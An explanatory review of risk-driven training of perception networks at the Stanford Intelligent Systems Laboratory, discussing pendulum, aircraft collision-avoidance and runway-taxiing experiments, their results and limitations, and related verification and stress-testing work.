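# Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory

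## A pendulum balanced by camera: the training loss and the choice of data

A robot or aircraft that acts on camera images needs a perception system and a controller. The perception system turns the images into an estimate of the state, the quantities that describe the situation, and the controller chooses an action from that estimate. Together with the environment they form a closed loop, because each action changes what the camera sees next. Some perception errors do no harm in this loop, while others lead to an accident.

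*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to train a perception network so that the errors it still makes are less likely to cause an accident. Researchers at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory developed the method with colleagues in Edinburgh. It scores each possible error by its effect on the whole closed loop, then uses the scores in the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, or in the choice of training data.

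The paper's running example is a simulated inverted pendulum. An inverted pendulum, a standard test problem in control engineering, is a rod hinged at the bottom that topples unless a motor keeps pushing it back towards the vertical. Its state consists of the angle from the vertical, θ, and the angular velocity, ω, so the whole state space can be shown on a flat plot.

The perception system is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. It estimates θ and ω from two consecutive camera frames of the rod, because a single frame carries no information about speed. A fixed rule then turns the estimate into a torque. The rule computes a target velocity, sign(θ)·√(60(1 − cos θ)), adds the estimated ω, and applies the negative of the sum as the torque, up to a limit of 2 newton metres (N·m) in either direction. The system fails once the rod leans π/4 (45°) to either side. This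 controller keeps the pendulum upright when given the true state, so falls in the experiments come from perception errors. Some error is unavoidable because the images are noisy and coarse and the network is small.

The rod is 1 m long and weighs 1 kg, so gravity pulls it over with a torque of about 5 sin θ N·m. The motor can supply at most 2 N·m, which is too little once the rod leans more than about 0.41 radians, or 24°. A rod at rest beyond that angle will fall regardless of the angle estimated from the camera image, although the system doesn't count as having failed until the rod reaches 45°.

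### A loss that counts the direction of an error

Training normally minimises the mean squared error, which treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size alike, even though they affect the pendulum differently. Suppose the pendulum is still at an angle of 0.2 radians. With a perfect estimate, the controller's rule gives a torque of −1.09 N·m, just enough to overcome gravity's 0.99 and bring the rod slowly back. Estimation errors of +0.2 and −0.2 both give a squared error of 0.04. With an error of +0.2, the estimated angle is 0.4 and the rule gives −2.18, which the torque limit cuts to −2, so the rod returns faster than with a perfect estimate. With an error of −0.2, the estimated angle is zero, so the controller applies no torque and the rod tips further over.

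Errors in the estimated velocity can speed up the fall. If the rod is falling but the estimate has it upright and swinging back at 1 radian per second, the controller applies a torque to stop that swing, which pushes the rod in the direction it is falling.

A specification that gives only the typical size of the errors loses this distinction. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same pendulum and 45° limit, examines how large the errors can be before the chance of failure reaches 10%. The study assumed normally distributed errors centred on zero, varied the spread in angle and in velocity over a 21 × 21 grid, and ran 10,000 simulations at each point. The resulting map is useful to someone buying or certifying a perception system, but it covers only networks that err equally often in both directions,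 not those deliberately biased towards the safer side. Recent evidence from robot manipulation suggests that error size can mislead in other ways too. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) compares a real state estimator with artificial Gaussian noise of similar median error, about half a millimetre. The real estimator preserved 6.5 percentage points less of the benefit of a safety filter. Its errors were larger on the objects that mattered to the task, with a median of 2.85 mm.

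Corso and colleagues build the difference into training by adding a second term to the loss:

risk-sensitive loss = L(s, ŝ) + λ ρ(s, ŝ − s)

Here s is the true state, ŝ is the estimate, and L is the ordinary loss, which is the squared error in this case. The risk function ρ is the average future cost over the worst share of outcomes after a given error in a given state, and the parameter α sets how small that share is. The cost is a number for how badly a run ends, which for the pendulum means how far the rod is leaning. The constant λ sets the weight of the risk term relative to L. The paper gives no value for λ in the pendulum runs, so it is hard to judge how much weight the risk term needed to produce the results below.

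For a single error ε, the loss is ε² + λρ(ε). Its slope is zero at the minimum, so 2ε = −λρ′(ε). If the risk falls as ε grows, as it does when the rod leans to the positive side, the best ε is a small positive number. The loss therefore rewards the network for slightly overstating the lean. Even a network that could read the angle perfectly would learn to give slightly inaccurate estimates, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how well ρ describes the control loop in which the network will run.

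The second term, the risk term, affects training according to how steeply the risk ρ changes with the error in the estimate, not how dangerous the state is. A fairly safe state where the risk changes steeply therefore has more influence through this term than a state where the rod can no longer be kept from falling. Training adjusts the network using the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change in the estimate lowers the loss fastest. When the rod is certain to fall, ρ is high but equally high for every error, so no change in the estimate lowers it and the gradient of the risk term is zero. Such a state affects training only through the squared error, as in ordinary training.

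The cost that follows one error also depends on the errors the network makes afterwards. Corso and colleagues therefore used an error model, an assumed probability distribution over perception errors in each state. Working backwards from the end of a run, they computed how likely each future cost was on a grid of states and errors, which took under a minute on one processor, and interpolated linearly between grid points. Training required a gradient, but their automatic differentiation software could not easily differentiate through an interpolated table. So for each value of α, they trained another small network, with one hidden layer of 64 units, to approximate the table, and used it in the loss. The perception network therefore learns from two successive approximations, though the second is modest because there are only two state variables and two error variables.

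*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) leaves the training unchanged and applies the bias at run time. Its method finds which true states are consistent with the network's reading and passes the riskiest of them to the controller. Unlike the training loss, this method comes with a proof that the system stays within a safe set. The proof requires that the network's errors stay within bounds fixed beforehand, and that states can be ranked by risk so that any action that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky one safe.

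### Choosing the states to train on

The second use of ρ leaves the loss as it was and changes the training examples. Many states teach the network little that bears on safety. Corso and colleagues give each state a risk weight:

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

The first term is the risk after the worst error in the set under consideration, and the second is the risk after no error. Their difference measures how much accurate perception can reduce risk in that state. The maximum does not depend on how likely each error is, so an error counts in full even if the network would seldom make it.

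The cost in the pendulum problem is the size of the angle at the end of a 20-step episode, capped at π/4, or about 0.79. When the rod leans far over and is moving outwards, it will fall whatever the controller does, so both terms are near the cap and the weight is close to zero. On a plot of angle against velocity, these states fill two opposite corners. Between them runs a diagonal band of states from which the rod can recover. The band is wider if the next estimate is exact than if it is the worst one possible, and the weight is highest in the strips that make up the difference, where the estimate determines whether the rod falls.

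The method uses rejection sampling to turn the weights into a training set. A program draws a state at random from the whole space, keeps it with a probability proportional to w(s), and repeats until the set is full. This takes almost no computation in a simulator, because rejected states don't have to be rendered as images. Rejection sampling suits a designer who can put the system in any state, and would be much more awkward with real-world photographs.

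Unlike the loss, which changes the direction of the errors, the weights change where the network is accurate. A regression loss pushes all errors towards zero, so extra examples in the sensitive strips should shrink the errors there but reduce accuracy where it has little effect on the outcome.

### The two experiments

Corso and colleagues tested each technique separately, running five trials for every setting. In each trial, they had the finished system balance the pendulum 100 times from random starting states, with each run lasting at most 500 time steps, and took the mean time to failure. The highest possible score was 500 steps, or 25 seconds at 0.05 seconds a step.

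To test the loss, the researchers trained networks on 10,000 examples drawn uniformly from the state space, with noise added to the images to make the task harder. Networks trained with the ordinary squared-error loss kept the rod up for a mean of 234 ± 62 steps (standard error over the five trials). Adding the risk term raised the mean to 492 ± 6. To test the choice of data, they used only 50 examples. Uniform sampling gave 152 ± 89 steps, while sampling by risk weight gave 500 ± 0, with the rod staying up in all 500 runs.

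The main text reports those figures, each from the best α for its experiment, and an appendix reports the rest. At α = 0 the risk function is the average future cost, and as α approaches 1 it includes only the very worst outcomes.

| Training | Risk-sensitive loss (10,000 examples) | Risk-weighted data (50 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 234 ± 62 | 152 ± 89 |
| α = 0.00 | 492 ± 6 | 334 ± 102 |
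| α = 0.20 | 473 ± 18 | 500 ± 0 |
| α = 0.50 | 486 ± 12 | 404 ± 86 |
| α = 0.80 | 489 ± 8 | 438 ± 59 |
| α = 0.99 | 391 ± 59 | 273 ± 65 |

The result for the loss is more solid than the result for the choice of data. Every α from 0 to 0.8 roughly doubles the baseline score, and the differences among those four rows are no larger than chance would produce. The best score is at α = 0, the plain average. The experiment therefore supports scoring errors by their consequences, but it gives no sign that focusing on the worst outcomes helped. It also didn't include a simpler comparison, such as multiplying a network's angle estimates by 1.2. Given how the controller behaves at 0.2 radians, that might have produced part of the gain.

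The data column is much noisier. A standard error of 89 around a mean of 152 implies that the five baseline trials differed widely. One trial that balanced for the full 500 steps and four that averaged about 65 would give almost exactly those figures. Such variation is unsurprising because a random draw of only 50 examples may miss the sensitive strips. The perfect score at α = 0.2 is probably partly luck, since it sits between 334 at α = 0 and 404 at α = 0.5, and it is hard to think of a reason why the method should peak so sharply there. All five weighted settings beat uniform sampling on average, but for α = 0 and α = 0.99 the gap is only a little over one standard error of the difference, and five more trials could plausibly close it. The results suggest that weighting helps when data are very scarce, but they are too noisy to establish by how much.

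The values in both columns drop at α = 0.99. Corso and colleagues tentatively attribute this to too much pessimism. If the calculation always assumes the worst run of future errors, there may be no state from which the pendulum can be saved, and then training would not reward accuracy in any state. This is the flat-risk problem from earlier, extended to the whole state space. ρ is near its ceiling for every error, so its slope and the risk weights shrink towards zero. Taken literally, this explanation is too strong for the loss experiment, because the squared-error term still rewards accuracy everywhere. Performance should therefore fall back towards the baseline but not below it, and the result of 391 steps is between the baseline and the other settings.

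Researchers who train controllers by reinforcement learning have met a similar problem. They often optimise the average over the worst outcomes, the same measure of risk, by generating many runs and learning only from the bottom few per cent. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out that if those runs all end equally badly, the gradient disappears and learning stops, most likely early in training when nearly everything goes wrong. They instead keep all the runs and cap the scores of the good ones. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe the same failure and add a second term to the objective that draws on all the data. The pendulum work discards no runs, because the risk is calculated before the perception network starts to learn. Its loss already has a second term that uses every example, which may be why even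 the most pessimistic setting did better than the baseline.

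## Detecting another aircraft in time to avoid it

In the main experiment by Corso and colleagues, a camera on one aircraft, the ownship, takes pictures of the sky ahead, and a neural network decides whether they contain another aircraft, the intruder. Pilots look for other aircraft through the window, but a drone has no pilot on board. Cameras could also help crewed aircraft. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) note in their review, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, that gliders and ultralights may carry no transponder, the radio device that answers queries from other aircraft. Other aircraft then need radar or an optical sensor to find them.

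### The detector and the controller

The detector is YOLOv5s, a small version of a widely used object-detection network, with 7.2 million trainable parameters. It draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Corso and colleagues trained the baseline version on 10,000 images of the airspace around Palo Alto, California, from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. They placed the intruder at random in the camera's field of view, with every position equally likely.

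The researchers modelled the controller loosely on ACAS X, the newest family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft. Its predecessor TCAS, which large airliners must carry, projects both flight paths in straight lines and applies a long set of handwritten rules. ACAS X instead uses a table that lists the expected penalty for every available manoeuvre in each situation, and it picks the manoeuvre with the lowest penalty. Engineers compute the table by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment the aircraft would meet and works backwards one time step at a time, averaging over the ways each aircraft might move.

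The version in the experiment has three actions: climb at 8 metres per second, descend at 8 metres per second, or do nothing. It chooses among them using five quantities:

- whether an intruder is present
- the altitude difference between the two aircraft, h
- the rate at which h is changing
- the previous action, which lets the controller avoid needless reversals
- the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, τ

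Because the controller only manoeuvres vertically, τ can stand in for everything about the horizontal motion, which keeps the table small.

The camera supplies only the first of the five. Once the detector finds an intruder, the ownship queries the intruder by radio and obtains the other four without error. If the detector misses the intruder, the controller does nothing, however close it is. The perception error ε is therefore 0 for a detection and 1 for a miss.

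### What a miss costs

The cost is zero until τ reaches zero, and then it is 150 − |h|, with h in metres. The cost is 120 for aircraft that pass 30 m apart vertically and zero for a gap of 150 m. Corso and colleagues count a near mid-air collision (NMAC) when two aircraft are within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally at the same time. The cost therefore keeps falling as the vertical gap grows from 50 m to 150 m, even though these passes are not NMACs, so a design that minimises the cost does not necessarily minimise the number of NMACs.

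How much risk a missed detection adds also depends on how likely the detector is to find the intruder later. To estimate that likelihood, the researchers ran the baseline detector on 10,000 images spread evenly over the state space and fitted a very small network to the results. This error model gives the probability of detection from τ and the size of h. In the risk calculation, detection in each later image is an independent random event with that probability.

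Real misses are unlikely to be so independent. An aircraft that is hard to see against a hillside in one image will probably be hard to see in the next. The baseline's detection rate on a test set was 38%, and at that rate five independent looks would all fail about 9% of the time. If the same background hides the intruder throughout, all five could fail far more often, and a miss at long range would be a worse sign than the calculation implies.

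Turning these costs into a training loss takes one more step. The detector reports an aircraft only when its confidence p exceeds a threshold, so the risk jumps at the threshold and is flat on both sides of it, which leaves no gradient to learn from. Corso and colleagues therefore blend the two outcomes in proportion to the confidence:

ρ(s, p) = p·Q(s, 0) + (1 − p)·Q(s, 1)

Q(s, 0) is the risk after a detection in state s, and Q(s, 1) is the risk after a miss. Collecting the terms in p gives

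ρ(s, p) = Q(s, 1) − p·[Q(s, 1) − Q(s, 0)]

When a miss is the riskier outcome, the bracketed expression equals the risk weight w(s) from the pendulum example. The risk term is then Q(s, 1) − p·w(s), which falls linearly as the confidence p rises.

Suppose that in one state, failing to detect the other aircraft carries a risk of 100 and detecting it carries a risk of 20. The risk term is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 68 at a confidence of 0.4 and 52 at 0.6, so each extra 0.1 of confidence lowers it by 8. In a state where it is almost too late to act and the risks are 100 and 95, the same increase lowers it by only 0.5.

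With the pendulum, the risk term could bias the network toward overestimates rather than underestimates. When an intruder is present, a detector can err only by missing it, so the risk term can only give some states more weight than others. The risk-weighted choice of training data also does this.

The two methods still differ in how they treat a complete miss. YOLOv5 computes its confidence p by passing a raw score through an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends. The gradient of the risk term with respect to the raw score is proportional to w(s)·p(1 − p), so for the same w(s) it is about 13 times smaller at a confidence of 0.02 than at 0.5. The risk term therefore does little for intruders that the detector overlooks entirely. The gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss is roughly 1 − p in size, which is close to its maximum for these intruders, and training on extra images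 of them multiplies its effect.

The weights depend on the time left to avoid a collision. If the aircraft are nearly level with each other and τ is close to zero, they will collide even if the detector detects the intruder, so the weight is low. The weight is also low when τ is large, because the detector will have more chances, and when the aircraft are far apart in altitude. It is highest when a detection now leaves just enough time to escape. Moving 50 metres vertically at 8 metres per second takes a little over six seconds, plus the time needed to reach that rate. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 50 metres per second each are more than 600 metres apart that long before they meet, so the intruder is small in the image.

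### The test on 1,000 encounters

Corso and colleagues compared four designs: the baseline, the risk-sensitive loss, the risk-weighted data, and both together. They trained three networks for each design and tested them in 1,000 simulated encounters. In every encounter, two aircraft approached each other nearly head-on in straight lines, reached their closest point after 40 seconds, and would have had a near mid-air collision (NMAC) if neither had maneuvered.

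They also measured each detector on 1,000 separate images with the intruder placed uniformly in view. Precision is the share of reported aircraft that are real, and recall is the share of real aircraft that the detector reports.

| Design | NMACs compared with baseline | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.03 |
| Risk-sensitive loss | slightly fewer | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
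| Risk-weighted data | 33% fewer | 0.77 ± 0.01 | 0.39 ± 0.01 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.39 ± 0.01 |

The paper charts the NMAC counts on an axis that reaches 600, which suggests that even the best design left many of the 1,000 encounters unresolved. This is unsurprising because the detectors miss about six in ten aircraft in the test images.

The gain in safety must come from which aircraft the detector finds, not from a lower detection threshold. Lowering the threshold also makes a detector safer, because it reports more aircraft, but it raises more false alarms. Recall would then rise and precision would fall, and neither moved by more than the noise. Suppose the decisive states make up 5% of the uniform test images and recall in those states rises from 0.38 to 0.60. Overall recall would rise by only 0.01, the change in the table, while many more encounters would end safely.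 In the one encounter that the paper plots in detail, the network trained with both techniques detects the intruder earlier and more often than the baseline.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the weighted data. Adding the loss removed about 6% of the remaining NMACs, but with only three networks per design, this is weak evidence that the loss helps. In the pendulum experiments, by contrast, the loss gave the more reliable gain. The difference may be partly due to the loss's weak effect on complete misses, or to a poor choice of λ, the weight on the risk term. The researchers published their code, but the paper doesn't report the value of λ here either. They drew the weighted data at α = 0, so the 33% reduction, like the best pendulum result for the loss, was achieved without focusing on the worst outcomes.

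The speeds and headings in the training images may also explain some or all of the 33% improvement. To turn a chosen h and τ into an image, the researchers also had to pick speeds and headings. They used the same ranges as in the test encounters, with speeds between 45 and 55 metres per second and relative headings between 120° and 240°. The baseline's training images showed intruders pointing in any direction, so they included fewer of the near-head-on views used in the test than the risk-weighted images did. Training a network on images with the same speeds and headings but no risk weighting would have separated the two effects. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that the new training set was much better than the old one, but not how much of the improvement came from the risk weights.

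Several assumptions make the simulated task easier than the real one. The most generous is that the system knows an intruder's altitude, vertical speed and distance once it detects the aircraft. An intruder that could supply these values by radio would have a transponder, so the ownship could find it without a camera. For a glider without a transponder, the system would have to estimate the values from the image, and errors in those estimates could matter as much as missed detections.

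The second simplification is that Corso and colleagues leave false alarms out of the risk function, on the grounds that false alarms reduce efficiency but do not cause collisions. That is reasonable with only two aircraft, but in busier airspace a needless climb could take the ownship towards a third. Pilots also stop trusting a system that often gives false alarms, and the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues describes excessive alerts as a persistent problem with TCAS. The review's main measure of operational suitability is the alert rate in encounters that pose no danger, and the 2022 test set contains no such encounters.

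Finally, the method assumes that each perception error depends only on the current state. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes systems that combine successive images into a track. ACAS X combines successive sensor readings in this way, so the risk function would need to be extended before it could guide the design of a camera for such a system.

### A larger benchmark

The group then gave other researchers a way to run this kind of test. In *AVOIDDS*, Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023) released 72,000 labelled X-Plane images and a simulator that runs a detector through complete encounters. The images cover six cloud conditions, three types of intruder aircraft and the areas around four American airports.

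They trained two detectors with the newer YOLOv8s network and without the risk-driven techniques, one on the full training set and the other on 6,944 images taken in fair weather around Palo Alto before mid-afternoon. In 8,640 encounters that would all have led to an NMAC without evasive action, the NMAC rate was 14.3% with the first detector and 16.5% with the second. These rates are not comparable with the 2022 results because the benchmark uses faster aircraft, a different detector and the standard definition of an NMAC, which is a separation of less than 100 feet (30 m) vertically and 500 feet (152 m) horizontally.

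The benchmark is good evidence that image scores can rank detectors in the wrong order. The detector with narrower training had higher recall (0.928 against 0.907), and its system issued slightly more alerts but had more NMACs. There were enough images and encounters that chance is unlikely to explain the difference in recall or in NMACs. Recall depends on the confidence threshold, so a different threshold in flight might explain part of the mismatch. Mean average precision, which covers many thresholds and also measures how well the boxes fit, ranked the detectors correctly, with 0.764 for the one with narrower training and 0.866 for the other.

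Smyers and colleagues emphasise a different case. Their detectors scored best on images of the Boeing 737, the largest of the three intruders, but the NMAC rate for the 737 was between those for the two smaller aircraft. For the detector with the full training, it was 14.1%, compared with 13.2% for the King Air, a twin-engined propeller aircraft. That gap is only about one standard error, so the reversal may be due to chance. Even so, near-perfect detection of the 737, with a recall of 0.988, brought no clear gain in safety. At that level of recall, the outcome may depend on other parts of the system.

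### Flight tests with a different approach

*Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-based system that a group at Carnegie Mellon University has flown. Its cameras and computing hardware weigh 1.6 kg, light enough for a drone to carry. The system needs no reply from the other aircraft because its network estimates distance from the image. The researchers put the safety requirement in the controller, using a control barrier function, rather than including risk in the detector's training.

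This function assigns each situation a number based on the distance between the aircraft and their closing speed. A negative number means the situation is safe. Fifty times a second, the controller computes the smallest change to the planned flight that keeps the number from rising towards zero too quickly. If the drone can always make the required change, and the intruder holds its course and speed, the number never becomes positive and the aircraft stay apart.

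The proof also requires that the detector never miss the intruder, and the system often failed in tests where the detector lost track of it. Kapoor and colleagues simulated 12,000 encounters in which the planned flight would have brought the drone too close to the other aircraft. The system failed in 10% of the encounters with the intruder above the horizon. It failed in 91% of those with the intruder below the horizon, because the detector could not keep track of an aircraft against rapidly changing ground. The few real flights followed the same pattern, with no failures in six slower encounters above the horizon and four in six below it. Both runs of the fastest test, a head-on approach at 144 km/h, ended safely.

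The 2022 error model leaves out persistent misses like the failures below the horizon. These failures also show why the detector still needs work even when the controller is safe. Risk-weighted training could supply such a controller with detections when they matter most, if the risk calculation accounted for long runs of misses.

### The route to approval

Regulators would require much more evidence than any of these tests provide. ACAS X can already accept data from optical and infrared cameras alongside transponders and radar. Katz and colleagues caution in their review that such sensors are difficult to model, and developers must measure what the sensors can detect and work out how well they need to perform. The group attempted the second task in its 2023 study of perception requirements.

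Developers tested the version of ACAS X for large aircraft in simulation, using encounters drawn from statistical models that researchers had built from nine months of radar tracks over the United States. Such models include turns, climbs and changes of speed, which straight-line encounters omit. The developers then flew 279 scripted encounters in two campaigns, and later operated the system on ordinary flights for nine months, which revealed further faults in the alerts and the tracking. Standards bodies published the logic as computer code, and aviation authorities set out how manufacturers must implement it.

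A neural network that takes images as input fits this process poorly, because engineers can inspect the ACAS X table entry by entry but cannot list every image a camera might produce. The review concludes that certifying systems with neural networks will require new regulatory processes that consider "the broader system context in which they ...". A risk function could help by identifying the states in which a missed aircraft matters most, which is where a regulator should ask for the most test images.

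## Taxiing aircraft, and how safety tests can inform design

The same laboratory had earlier studied an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. Those were safety validation studies, in which the researchers looked for ways a finished network could fail. Corso and colleagues ran no taxiing experiment, and their 2022 paper mentions taxiing only in its related work section and in an appendix, as an earlier case of researchers collecting images from the X-Plane 11 simulator. The taxiing studies are still relevant to risk-driven design because they trace how perception errors build up into an accident, which the risk function also has to do.

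### The taxiing system

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, simulated a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engined propeller aircraft, taxiing at 5 metres per second. A camera on the right wing takes one image a second. From each image the perception network estimates the crosstrack position p, the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway's direction. Both are positive on one side and negative on the other.

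The software crops out the sky and the nose of the aircraft, then shrinks the picture to 8 × 16 grey pixels. Each pixel is the average of only the 16 brightest points in its patch, so the painted lines stay visible. The software also shifts every image to the same average brightness, which helps the network handle changing light. Because the input is so small, a network of 32 hidden units is enough.

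The controller steers in proportion to the two estimates. A later study of the same network gives the steering angle as φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, with angles in degrees. An aircraft 5 m off the centreline and parallel to it therefore steers 3.7° back towards the middle.

In ordinary conditions this works well. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations under four kinds of cloud, with the aircraft starting up to 5 m off the centreline and up to 20° off the heading. After 20 seconds it was never much more than a metre from the centreline.

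### Searching for a failure

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, but the program controls the environment instead of the aircraft. Here it alters the camera images slightly. It earns the most reward by using the most probable alterations that make the aircraft stray more than 10 m from the centreline. If the aircraft gets 200 m down the runway without failing in this way, the program receives a large penalty, which grows with the aircraft's distance from failure.

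An image with 128 pixels can be altered in far too many ways to try them all. Julian and colleagues used Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks, to choose the pattern of changes. Given an image and a limit δ on how far any pixel may change, repeated queries to Marabou find the pattern that pushes the steering furthest in one direction. The search then only has to pick a direction and a size for each image. The researchers assumed that δ follows a normal distribution centred on zero, so large disturbances count as less likely than small ones.

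The researchers tried two search algorithms. Monte Carlo tree search explores a branching tree of disturbance sequences from one starting position, and took one to six hours. Deep Q-learning trains a second network to rate disturbances from any starting position, and took 24 to 36 hours. The table gives some of the results, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a more probable sequence.

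| Search | Choices per image | Largest pixel change | Images until failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 | 0.027 | no failure | – |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.028 | 26 | −126 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.035 | 21 | −148 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.040 | 11 | −98 |
| Tree search | 6 | 0.035 | 46 | −250 |
| Deep Q-learning | 6 | 0.035 | 27 | −167 |

At 0.040, pushing the steering the same way in every image is enough to send the aircraft off the taxiway. At 0.035 it isn't, but the search found a less obvious way to do it, turning the aircraft right and then sharply left across the centreline and off the other side. A tester who tried only steady pushes would have passed the network at that level. Random noise would also have missed the problem, since the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m even when the researchers drew 5,000 random patterns for each image and used the strongest.

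The disturbed images also suggested a cause. The alterations darkened the lines at the taxiway's edges, and the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, where the network was most vulnerable to the attack. Julian and colleagues then replayed the attack from different points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed in a gap and stayed on the taxiway when it crossed at a dash.

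That diagnosis is the most useful result, and the likelihoods are the weakest. The six choices at 0.035 include the two that produced the 21-image failure, so the tree search could have found that sequence again. It returned a much less probable one, so it missed the most likely failure even by its own measure. The measure also depends only on the size of a disturbance, so it treats a pattern computed to deceive the network as being as likely as random speckle of the same size, although random speckle never caused a failure. The scores fit a standard deviation of 0.01, so the weakest successful attack needed 26 images in a row with a disturbance of 2.8 standard deviations. These results do not give an accident rate. A search that finds no failure also does not show that none exists, as Corso and colleagues point out in their review of this work.

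### Proving where the aircraft can go

A proof has to cover every image the camera might produce. Even with only two brightness levels per pixel, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible 128-pixel images, and most of them look nothing like a runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, avoided this problem by training another network to generate the images.

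Their generator takes p, θ and two extra numbers that vary the appearance of the scene, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. They trained it on 10,000 simulator images from a 200 m stretch of runway, alongside a second network that learned to tell generated images from simulator images. Verification tools cannot easily handle that kind of generator, so the researchers trained a simpler network to copy its output and fed the simpler network's images into the taxiing network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, and its output determines the steering angle.

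The researchers divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree. For every cell, a verification program bounded the steering angles that any generated image could produce. The equations of motion give the next state:

p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed, Δt is the time step and L is the 5 m between the front and back wheels. Putting the extreme values into these equations gives a box that contains every possible next state, and the method treats every cell that the box touches as reachable. Some of those cells are not actually reachable, so the method can raise false alarms, but it cannot wrongly label a cell safe for the images it covers.

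To find out whether the aircraft could leave the runway, Katz and colleagues marked the cells more than 10 m off the centreline, then repeatedly marked any cell that could lead to a marked one. From an unmarked cell, the aircraft can never leave the runway. The unmarked cells span the runway's full width as long as the heading error is fairly small. The marked cells on the runway lie near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. The researchers also computed which cells the aircraft could reach over time, starting from every position on the runway with a heading error under 10°. The set of reachable cells shrank towards the centreline and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so the aircraft stays near the middle from then on.

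This is a much stronger result than 400 successful simulations, but it holds only for images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on images of one stretch of one runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8 after early results showed flawed images at the extremes. That is a reasonable fix, but it means the proof doesn't cover those images.

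To check the generator, they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. On their scale, a distance of 1 equals changing one pixel from white to black. Changing all 128 pixels by 0.028 moves an image by only 0.32, yet disturbances of that size were enough to steer the aircraft off the taxiway in the 2020 study. Together, the results show that the network can give very different outputs for a real image and a generated one close to it. They don't conflict, because the generator was not trained to add adversarial noise.

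Researchers outside the group have described the same difficulty. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) treats image generators as the state of the art, and notes that no established method can model the full range of images a camera might capture. The taxiing problem remains a standard test, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the same network and steering rule in a case study.

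### From a safety test to a training signal

*Safe machine learning-based perception via closed-loop analysis* (Katz, 2023) combines the design and validation work, with two contributions on safe design and two on formal verification. The taxiing proof and the risk function use closely related calculations. The proof works backwards from the edge of the runway and records whether each state could lead to failure. The risk function also works backwards from a bad outcome, but it records a cost instead of a yes or no, and it does so separately for each perception error. A map of unsafe states only shows a designer where the system might fail. The risk function can be used in training because its extra detail gives the direction in which an estimate should move to make failure less likely.

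Taxiing can illustrate this with a sketch, which is not an experiment from the 2022 paper. Suppose the cost is the aircraft's final distance from the centreline, capped at 10 m. Estimation errors change the steering by 0.74 times the error in position p plus 0.44 times the error in heading θ. If the network overstates p by 1 m and understates θ by 1.68°, the errors cancel and the aircraft steers correctly. If it overstates both by the same amounts, the steering is off by about 1.5°. A squared-error loss penalises the two cases equally. The first case would not affect the risk term, and the effect of the second would depend on where the aircraft was. If the aircraft is on the positive side and pointing outwards, overstating both values turns it back harder and lowers the risk, while understating both raises it.

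The risk weights would also vary across the runway. An aircraft half a metre from the edge and pointing 25° outwards leaves the runway in about a quarter of a second regardless of the network's estimate, so the weight is close to zero. The weight would also be low in the middle of the runway, where the system has time to recover from a bad estimate using later images. It would be higher for an aircraft 3 m from the edge and pointing 10° outwards. Correct steering straightens that aircraft in under two seconds, but if it holds its heading, it leaves the runway after three or four images.

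This calculation would miss the weakness that Julian and colleagues found because its state contains p and θ but not the aircraft's position relative to the dashes. It would lead a designer to collect more images near the edges but no more images of the gaps between dashes. A designer who had read the stress-test results could add that position to the state. The risk function shows which errors matter, but finding their causes requires a test on real or simulated images.

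Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), at the University of California and Boeing, used test results more directly, to retrain a taxiing network. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, they searched automatically for conditions that made an experimental Boeing system stray from the centreline, sorted the failures into distinct cases and confirmed the causes with further tests. The retrained network eliminated several of the failure cases and followed the centreline better overall. This approach needs a trained network to test. A designer can compute a risk function before the network exists, but has to guess what errors the network will make.

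### Requirements for a perception system

Closed-loop analysis can also produce a specification. In their 2023 study, Katz and colleagues worked out how good an aircraft detector must be to keep near mid-air collisions (NMACs) below 30% of encounters, a limit far too lenient for real aircraft but suitable for testing the method. They described a detector by its horizontal field of view and by two numbers that define a straight line along which the probability of detection falls with distance. They based the lines on the 2022 detectors and drew them at or below the measured detection rates. In 200 test encounters, these simplified detectors led to more NMACs than the real networks but preserved the trends in safety.

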